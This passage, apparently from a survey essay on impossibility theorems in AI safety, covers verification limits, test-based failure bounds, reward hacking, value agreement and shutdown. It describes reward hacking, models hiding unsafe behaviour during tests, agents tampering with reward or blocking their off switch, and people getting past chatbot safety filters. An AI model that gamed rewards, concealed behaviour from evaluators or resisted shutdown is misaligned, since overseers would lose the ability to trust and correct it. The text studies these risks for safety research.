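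Agarwal also derives a minimum size for the resulting gap. If a verifier tries n inputs, they divide the line into n + 1 intervals, and at least one interval has a length of 1/(n + 1) or more. Now put the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds in the middle of that interval. The verifier gets the same answers from every system whose threshold lies inside it, so it must reject them all, including the aligned ones in the lower half. That half has a length of at least

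1 / (2(n + 1))

After 9 queries, the gap is at least 0.05, and after 999 it is at least 0.0005.

This bound depends on choosing the boundary after the queries. If the verifier knows the boundary is 0.05, it can try 0.05. An output of 1 means θ is lower and the system is aligned. An output of 0 means the system is misaligned, unless θ is exactly 0.05. Even without knowing the boundary, a verifier can halve the range of possible thresholds with each query by choosing it based on the previous answers. After 20 queries, its gap is about one in two million, while the formula gives one in 42. A verifier that can read the system's parameters can look up θ without any queries. The example shows the limits of testing a system from outside with inputs fixed in advance. Developers can get around these limits with more information, though reading a large network's parameters is much easier than working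 out what they imply.

Agarwal also trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A sound tool certified parts covering up to 49 percent of the region, but could not certify parts covering 64 percent or more. The network was right on only 95 percent of a grid of test points, so it may have failed the requirement in places. If it did, the tool was correct not to certify the whole region.

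A certificate that covers only part of the input space is a domain restriction, so it is useful only if the system's real inputs stay within that part. Agarwal recommends specifying, for every safety claim, which of the three demands the verifier relaxes and what the guarantee does and does not cover.

### A rulebook with gaps

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Every approval must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. The theorem is that no system of certificates can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. Unsafe programs are easier to certify, because a record of the program taking a forbidden action, such as opening a safe, proves the violation. If the rule is instead that the program must eventually answer every request, no system of certificates can cover exactly the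 programs that comply or exactly those that don't.

The proof constructs a harmless program that the rulebook doesn't approve. The program searches for a certificate that would get its own code approved, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook approved the program, the program would open the safe, so a rulebook that never approves a harmful program can't approve this one. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program never opens the safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

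A verifier can escape the impossibility theorems if it doesn't have to approve every safe program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must approve and no unsafe ones, and it may reject anything else. The verifier for Linux kernel extensions works this way, rejecting any extension it can't prove safe. The drawback is that the list may leave out useful programs. In tests on tiny models of programs, a list of only the models with no forbidden operation included 72 percent of the safe models with three states, but only 47 percent of those with five. An AI assistant can reduce this problem by rewriting a rejected program in a form that the verifier can prove safe.

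Programs like the one in the proof are also rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for eight steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones, but running every program for 128 steps caught every unsafe program. These rates apply to random instructions, not to code from an AI model, and the forbidden operation was a single labelled instruction, which is easier to recognize than real harm.

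### Systems that change themselves

A developer may verify a system that later rewrites its own code. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next change will preserve its safety status. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status under the rule.

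Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it excludes rules that always preserve safety. Suppose a system may rewrite everything except a filter like the one Melo and colleagues describe. If the judge is correct and every version halts, the system can keep changing indefinitely and every version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers limit the permitted changes. But such limits also prevent the system from making some improvements, including any to the filter.

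Another escape is to halt the system after each change and verify the new version before it resumes. This takes time, and each check faces the difficulties already described. If the system keeps running during the check, the new version acts unverified until the check finishes.

Gumbau Mezquita also objects that checking one finite machine is not enough. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite machines. But a developer needs to verify only the machine in use and the successors it is allowed to have, so this objection is also weaker when the permitted changes are limited.

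### What a clean test record shows

Most developers test their systems instead of proving theorems about them, and accept some chance of failure. If a system fails independently with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, since any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time.

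Thus 3,000 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. That may be good enough for a single answer, but errors compound when an agent takes many steps. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent per step, the chance of 1,000 clean steps is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean steps at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.004% |
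| 3,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 99% |

The last column assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure spoils the task. An agent will do better than this if it notices and corrects its mistakes, and may do worse if it builds on them. Developers can avoid these assumptions by treating each complete task as one trial. If sixty tasks finish without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5 percent per task, regardless of how the steps depend on each other.

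Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites the aviation target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Showing by testing that an aircraft meets this target would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft, so engineers also rely on arguments about the design. Navaie doesn't recommend the same target for AI, because developers lack the data on past failures and the stable conditions that would make it meaningful.

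The 3/n bound also requires the trials to resemble actual use. If a company tests a chatbot in English and then releases it in Brazil, 3,000 clean trials provide no bound on its failure rate for questions in Portuguese. The bound no longer applies if the company changes the model, because the trials tested a different system.

An adversary can make a low failure rate irrelevant. A system that fails on one prompt in ten million has a 99.97 percent chance of passing 3,000 random tests, but someone who finds a failing prompt can keep using it. The doctors' clearinghouse didn't have this problem because nobody there had a reason to seek out the hard case. Chatbots do attract adversaries, and researchers have repeatedly found ways past their safety filters.

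Advanced models may also hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, Navaie warns, so a pass may be evidence of deception instead of safety. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, more tests of the same kind will lower the calculated bound without revealing anything about how the model behaves in use. Developers can make tests harder to distinguish from real work or monitor the model after release, but the bound then depends on the model not detecting the tests or the monitoring.

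The bound covers only failures that graders recognize. If graders miss half of all failures, 3,000 trials in which they find none give an upper bound of 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

### Are safe systems infinitely rare?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further than these results and argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One argument is geometric and represents each possible setting of a network's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Yao claims that the safe settings have measure zero in this space. Similarly, a line on a dartboard has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

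A randomly chosen system can have zero probability of being safe if safety requires an exact value. In Agarwal's example, suppose only a threshold of exactly 0 counts as safe. A random threshold between 0 and 1 then has zero probability of being safe, but if any threshold up to 0.05 is acceptable, the probability is 5 percent.

Even the set of perfectly safe networks needn't have measure zero. Suppose a tiny network computes the score wx + b for inputs x between 0 and 1, and does harm only if the score is positive. Every network with w between −0.5 and 0.5 and b between −1.5 and −0.5 is perfectly safe, and these networks fill a square of area 1 in parameter space. A network whose scores are all below zero by some margin stays safe when its parameters change slightly, whereas Yao's proof relies on such changes making a safe network unsafe.

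Yao anticipates the objection about tolerance, claiming in a note on robustness that, under general conditions, any impossibility result for zero error also holds for a positive error ε. The proof takes a smaller error δ and treats the networks with error up to ε as a subset of those with error up to δ. This is backwards, because the looser standard admits every network that the stricter one admits and usually more. The theorem also assumes that error changes continuously with the parameters, which points to the opposite conclusion. If some network has zero error, all networks close enough to it have an error below ε, and they normally fill a region of positive volume.

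Yao's own experiment also found safe policies. Of 50,000 simple policies with random parameters, 0.372 percent (about one in 270) had a hazard probability below 0.01. Such policies are rare but far from infinitely rare, and training searches for good parameters instead of drawing them at random.

The paper's separate argument about verification still holds if some error is tolerated, but only a tiny amount. Yao proves that verifying safety is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. The proof needs a tolerance below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits, so that even one bad input exceeds it. Yao says that high-stakes uses require an error rate of at most one in a billion, and that this falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. But 2^−m shrinks as systems grow, so at a tolerance of one in a billion, the proof covers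 only systems with 29 input bits or fewer. These have at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

Yao makes a better argument for worst-case guarantees, which is that a capable system with the wrong goals may search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. A low average error rate would then give little protection, just as it doesn't protect against a human adversary. This concern doesn't require safe systems to have measure zero, but it does depend on the system having the wrong goals and being able to act on them, which neither the geometry nor the complexity proof establishes.

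## Theorems about goals: proxy rewards, many values and shutdown

An AI system can acquire the wrong goals because its developers train it on a proxy, a reward that only approximates what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which the developers want short journeys but reward self-driving cars for raising the average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramps, which raises the average by letting highway traffic move freely but leaves drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Researchers call this reward hacking.

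### Proxies that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy unhackable, relative to a set of policies, if no policy in the set scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. A proxy is trivially unhackable if it gives every policy the same value or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

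Suppose a cleaning robot has the first three policies in this table:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean the whole house | 3 | 1 |
| B: clean only the kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Follow A with probability 10%, otherwise C | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For A, B and C alone, the proxy is unhackable and nontrivial. It doesn't distinguish B from C, but it never reverses a ranking. Adding the random policy in the last row makes the proxy hackable, because the proxy puts that policy above B and the true reward puts it far below. Making the chance of A smaller doesn't help, since any chance of A lifts the proxy above zero. Adding random mixtures of B and C would not make the proxy hackable, because it gives them all zero.

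If the robot may follow any policy, including random mixtures of policies, only trivial proxies are unhackable. To see why, suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. Suppose a third policy has the same true reward as a mixture that picks the best policy 60 percent of the time and the worst otherwise, but the same proxy reward as a mixture that picks the best only 40 percent of the time. The 50 percent mixture then has a lower true reward than the third policy but a higher proxy reward, which is a reversal. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

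This argument assumes a robot that can pick a policy at random and stick with it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for robots that choose their action afresh at every step, and for any set of policies that includes a region, however small, in which all the action probabilities can vary freely. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, because they include such a region.

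Finite sets of policies, by contrast, can guarantee a proxy reward that is neither equivalent to the true reward, nor hackable, nor trivial. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the numbers in the true reward until two policies are about to swap places, and stopping when they tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem omitted: when each policy is represented by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, the policies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, every reward function rises, falls or stays constant, so a proxy can only be equivalent, hackable or trivial. The same paper shows that finite sets give no such guarantee when the agent's error concerns how the world responds to its actions instead of the reward.

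Developers can enforce a finite set by letting a system choose only from a list of approved policies. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and constructing it this way requires the true reward. If the list is short, developers might as well test every policy on it. Ordinary training adjusts probabilities continuously, so the impossibility result applies to it. The definition is also very strict, since a single reversal makes a proxy hackable even if training would never reach the policies involved.

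### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues ask for less. They require only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated across the behaviour of some reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. Optimizing the proxy counts as reward hacking only if it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the correlation is r, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

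where each gain is over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the reward in question. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is zero if the new policy behaves like the reference policy and grows as it does more of what the reference policy rarely did. Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. A proxy gain of 1 then guarantees a true gain of 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.6 guarantees nothing. For a given χ², the proxy gain can be at most √χ². It may stay near that limit early in training, but once the easy improvements run out it falls behind, and the guarantee disappears.

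RLHF usually penalizes a different measure of departure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which allows more rare behaviour. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) compares the two measures for an action that the reference policy takes with a very small probability. If that probability is one in a million, a limit of 1 on χ² lets the new policy take the action about 0.1 percent of the time, while a limit of 1 on the KL divergence allows about 9.5 percent. The difference matters if the rare action is a string of nonsense that the proxy overrates.

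For agents that act over many steps, it also matters whether the penalty applies to the agent's choices or to the situations they lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in a simulator of diabetes patients, using a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the agent's choices but eventually takes patients far outside the healthy range.

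| Training method | True reward, diabetes (thousands) | True reward, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −47.6 | same as on choices |

Training on the true reward in the diabetes simulator gave −43.4, so the best penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. For a chatbot that gives one response at a time, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

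A KL limit does give a guarantee if the proxy's error always lies in a range of width w. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the average error can then change by at most w√(KL/2), so any proxy gain beyond that is real. With w = 0.2 and a KL divergence of 0.5, a proxy gain of 0.3 means a true gain of at least 0.2. A bound that ignores how far the policy has moved is much weaker for long tasks. In *Beyond Imitation* (2025), the possible loss over H steps is 2H times the largest error per step, so an error of 0.01 can cancel a gain of 20 over 1,000 steps.

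Staying close to the reference policy also limits how much a system can improve. In a simplified model where the rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that

true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A KL limit of 0.5 caps the gain at one standard deviation. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.001, the data cap it at 3.6 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise that cap only to 4.2. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a looser limit adds risk without raising the cap set by the data. The formula fitted their experiments closely, though the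 experiments used a large reward model in place of people.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider what happens without a limit. They study a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward based only on outcomes. For the result to be safe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × KL(V, v)

bits of information about the true reward. V is the lowest value that counts as safe, v is roughly the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward, and a is the largest average chance that the agent can bring about any particular outcome.

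They argue that this amount is prohibitive, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes and each outcome is very unlikely to be attainable. But if V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The conclusion therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured. The basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, although a second version allows outcomes to share values within known groups.

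Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some limit on optimization together do better than the best policy chosen without any information, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain. The theorem does not identify the proxy or the limit. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) refines their idea of catastrophe as the undoing of benefits that past human activity has produced.

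Developers can enforce a limit on departure. For a chatbot they can use the two models' probabilities to calculate the divergence, and for an agent they can estimate it with an extra network. They can't enforce a high correlation or a small error, only estimate these from a sample of human judgments and hope the estimates hold for behaviour the sample doesn't cover.

### Agreeing on many objectives

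A developer who distrusts proxies might try to convey all of people's values instead. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. N agents, some human and some artificial, discuss M objectives. They agree when, for each objective, every two agents' estimates differ by at most ε, except with probability δ. In the worst case, any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits at least proportional to

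M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair has to agree. Making the tolerance a hundred times tighter, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only doubles the bound. The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

Two more quantities matter for a narrower class of methods, in which agents first reconcile their starting beliefs and each bit of a message shifts those beliefs only modestly. D is the number of situations that an objective distinguishes, and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. The bound becomes

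M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to make D more than a billion. Nayebi's upper bound, which depends on the failure probability δ, shows that agents can agree after on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. Agents with limited computing power may do much worse. If their beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-million hazard, a sampling method can need about a million samples to reveal the difference.

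Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The general bound alone doesn't establish this, because it grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, M, so the bound for a thousand objectives is 200 times the bound for five. It becomes astronomical only if M is astronomical, for instance if people need a separate objective for every situation. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since two agents can share a mistaken estimate.

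### Putting the off switch first

Nayebi's escape is to align systems to a small, fixed set of safety objectives. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi chooses objectives meant to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 to define a corrigible agent as one that shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing its shutdown button or cause them to press it, builds only agents that also respect shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job.

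No single reward guarantees all of this in the environments that Nayebi considers. There the agent can tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the highest honest reward forever, whereas shutting down earns nothing. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the agent waits for human approval before acting.
2. Access to the switch: its action doesn't change the chance that the off switch works.
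3. Truthfulness: everything it tells the human is true.
4. Caution: its action leaves other goals about as achievable as before.
5. Usefulness: it performs the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights chosen so that no lower priority can outweigh a higher one. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and that usefulness ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without approval moves deference from 1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 20 points. Acting could add at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 2 for usefulness, a total of 19. It can't add points for access to the switch, because waiting already gives the best score there. The agent therefore waits, however valuable the task is.

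The guarantee depends on rewarding deference directly and capping the value of the task. Having five scores doesn't avoid the impossibility, because their total is still a single number. The basic version also limits the agent to acting, waiting or shutting down, and gives it no way to tamper with its reward.

Real agents would have to learn these scores and would plan imperfectly. Let m be the largest error in the learned total, and let c be the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. Nayebi proves that in a single step

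chance of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (c + 4m)

where the Δs are safety margins that follow from the weights. Failure means acting without approval, shutting down unprompted, lying or having an irreversible impact. In the example, Δ₁ is 20 − 19 = 1 and Δ₂ is 5. Δ₃ is 0.5 if the smallest impact that counts lowers the caution score by 0.5. If c and m are both 0.001, the chance of failure is at most 1.6 percent.

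Larger weights widen the margins, but they also magnify any errors in the scores. The bound also needs m to cover the worst error in any situation, which is as hard to establish as the accuracy of a proxy. Cutting the number of objectives to five doesn't reduce the number of situations. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents, and acknowledges that the remaining difficulty is learning accurate scores from data. If a limit of 1.6 percent applied separately to each step, the total over a hundred steps would be 160 percent, which guarantees nothing.

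Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can defer perfectly and still do harm on average if the human approves bad actions. A benefit is guaranteed only if the human refuses whenever the available information suggests that the action would be worse than shutting down. This depends on the supervisor, so developers can't ensure it by choosing the weights.

If an adversary may modify the agent, no algorithm can decide in general whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, for much the same reason as in Rice's theorem. The question is decidable over a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi gives an efficient randomized test for this case. Developers can enforce the limit by stopping the agent and retesting it, as long as the adversary hasn't disabled their means of stopping it.

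### Leaving some preferences open

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to make agents corrigible through the structure of their preferences. In 2024 Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. An important part of the problem is completeness, the requirement that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

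Suppose an agent in a factory can be shut down today after making 5 parts, or keep running and make either 10 or 20 parts in all. It prefers 20 to 10. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't be indifferent between shutdown and both of the longer runs, because it would then be indifferent between 10 and 20. It must therefore have a preference between shutdown and at least one of the longer runs, which gives it a reason to care whether its shutdown button is pressed.

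Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, the agent prefers 20 parts to 10 if both take two days, but has no preference between either outcome and being shut down today. This differs from indifference, because one extra part would make an indifferent agent choose the longer run, but would still leave this agent without a preference.

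This condition does not determine how the agent behaves under uncertainty. In 2025 Thornley showed that, with some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. Suppose the button has an even chance of being pressed today, and the agent would make one fewer part if it blocked the button. Blocking guarantees 19 parts, while leaving the button alone gives 12.5 on average, so an ordinary maximizer blocks it. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Blocking gives 4 parts instead of 5 if the agent runs for one day, and 19 instead of 20 if it runs for two. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone.

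The protection is weaker if interfering with the button has other benefits. If diverting the button's power supply would speed up production, the agent would make more parts whatever the length of the run, and its preferences would not stop it. Gaps in preferences can also lead an agent into bad trades. It might swap 20 parts for shutdown today, then swap that for 10 parts, ending up worse off. The agent can avoid this if it reliably follows a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down.

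Thornley and colleagues have suggested training agents by reducing the reward for a given trajectory length each time the agent chooses it. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random and performing well at each. In 2024 they reported that small agents in simple gridworlds learned to do this. Developers can enforce such a reward, but random choices in a gridworld are weak evidence about the preferences of a more capable system, so here too they have to hope that the training generalizes.

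Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued for giving up completeness in 2018 for a different reason, which is that some human values conflict. The argument draws on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Consider three populations:

- P has a million people with a welfare of 100 each.
- Q has the same million people, now at 101, and a billion others at 1.
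- R has as many people as Q, all with a welfare of 2.

Q seems no worse than P, because everyone in P is better off in Q and the extra people have lives worth living. R seems better than Q, because welfare in R is equally distributed and higher on average. But many people think P is better than R, so these judgments form a cycle. The philosopher Derek Parfit discovered this kind of paradox, and Gustaf Arrhenius later proved more general versions.

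Eckersley suggests that a system making high-stakes decisions should treat some of these comparisons as unsettled. At least two must stay open, because transitivity would settle a single open comparison from the others. A system can also assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the three judgments, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. For a cycle of n judgments, this minimum is 1/n.

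The system then needs another way to act when it has no answer. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and looking for a better option, but grants that none is ideal. Developers can enforce a rule that the system must ask a human whenever its ranking doesn't settle the choice. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. That would be much more valuable, but it is unproven.

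### Advice that helps both sides

Even a system with the right goals may be unable to help one person without helping another do harm. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they instead said they feared a coworker would do this to them and asked what to look out for, it listed the tactics.

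They model the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. The AI can find them, but its advice is public. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions conflict if the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender and can solve systems of linear equations:

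- The advice always lets the defender work out the best defence.
- In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker work out the best attack.
- Everyone receives the same advice and can interpret it.

Suppose the defender can guard one of two servers. A successful attack does 1 unit of damage on the first and 3 on the second, and an attack on a guarded server does none. The best defence guards the second server 75 percent of the time, which makes the expected damage 0.75 whichever server is attacked. The best attack targets the second server 25 percent of the time, which makes the expected damage the same whichever server is guarded. With thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones to use. An attacker who knows the best defence can learn this from it, and then only has to solve linear equations. The theorem covers almost all games of this kind, but the advice creates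 the conflict only if finding the best attack unaided is harder than solving linear equations, which computer scientists believe but haven't proved.

"Harm" has a narrow meaning here. A defender who follows the best defence loses at most 0.75 on average, whatever the attacker knows. So public advice can leave the defender better off than no advice, even if it also reveals the best attack.

Mattsson and colleagues also consider players who lack information instead of computing power. In one example with four equally likely situations, a defender who knows the situation can guarantee a win in two of them, and an informed attacker can do so in the other two. Each side wins half the time if the AI reveals nothing, and also if it reveals everything. If the AI reveals the situation only when it favours the defender, the defender wins 75 percent of the time. This softens the trade-off by giving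 up a different kind of completeness, that of the information shared. Developers can enforce such a policy if they know which facts help which side, but finding the best policy can be NP-hard.

Partial disclosure can also backfire when the players' interests aren't completely opposed. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker makes only a minor attack if it doesn't know which is true. If an AI is known to announce the defender's strength whenever it can, its silence reveals that the defender is weak and invites a major attack. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. A binding commitment to stay silent in both cases would prevent this.

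The most direct way to soften the main trade-off is to drop the assumption that the AI can't tell defenders from attackers. Developers already limit early access to some frontier models to approved users, and a system could also ask questions that only a real defender would find easy to answer. Developers can enforce checks on who gets access, but they can't ensure that the people who pass are honest. An attacker may invent a convincing story or behave well for several conversations if the advice is valuable enough.
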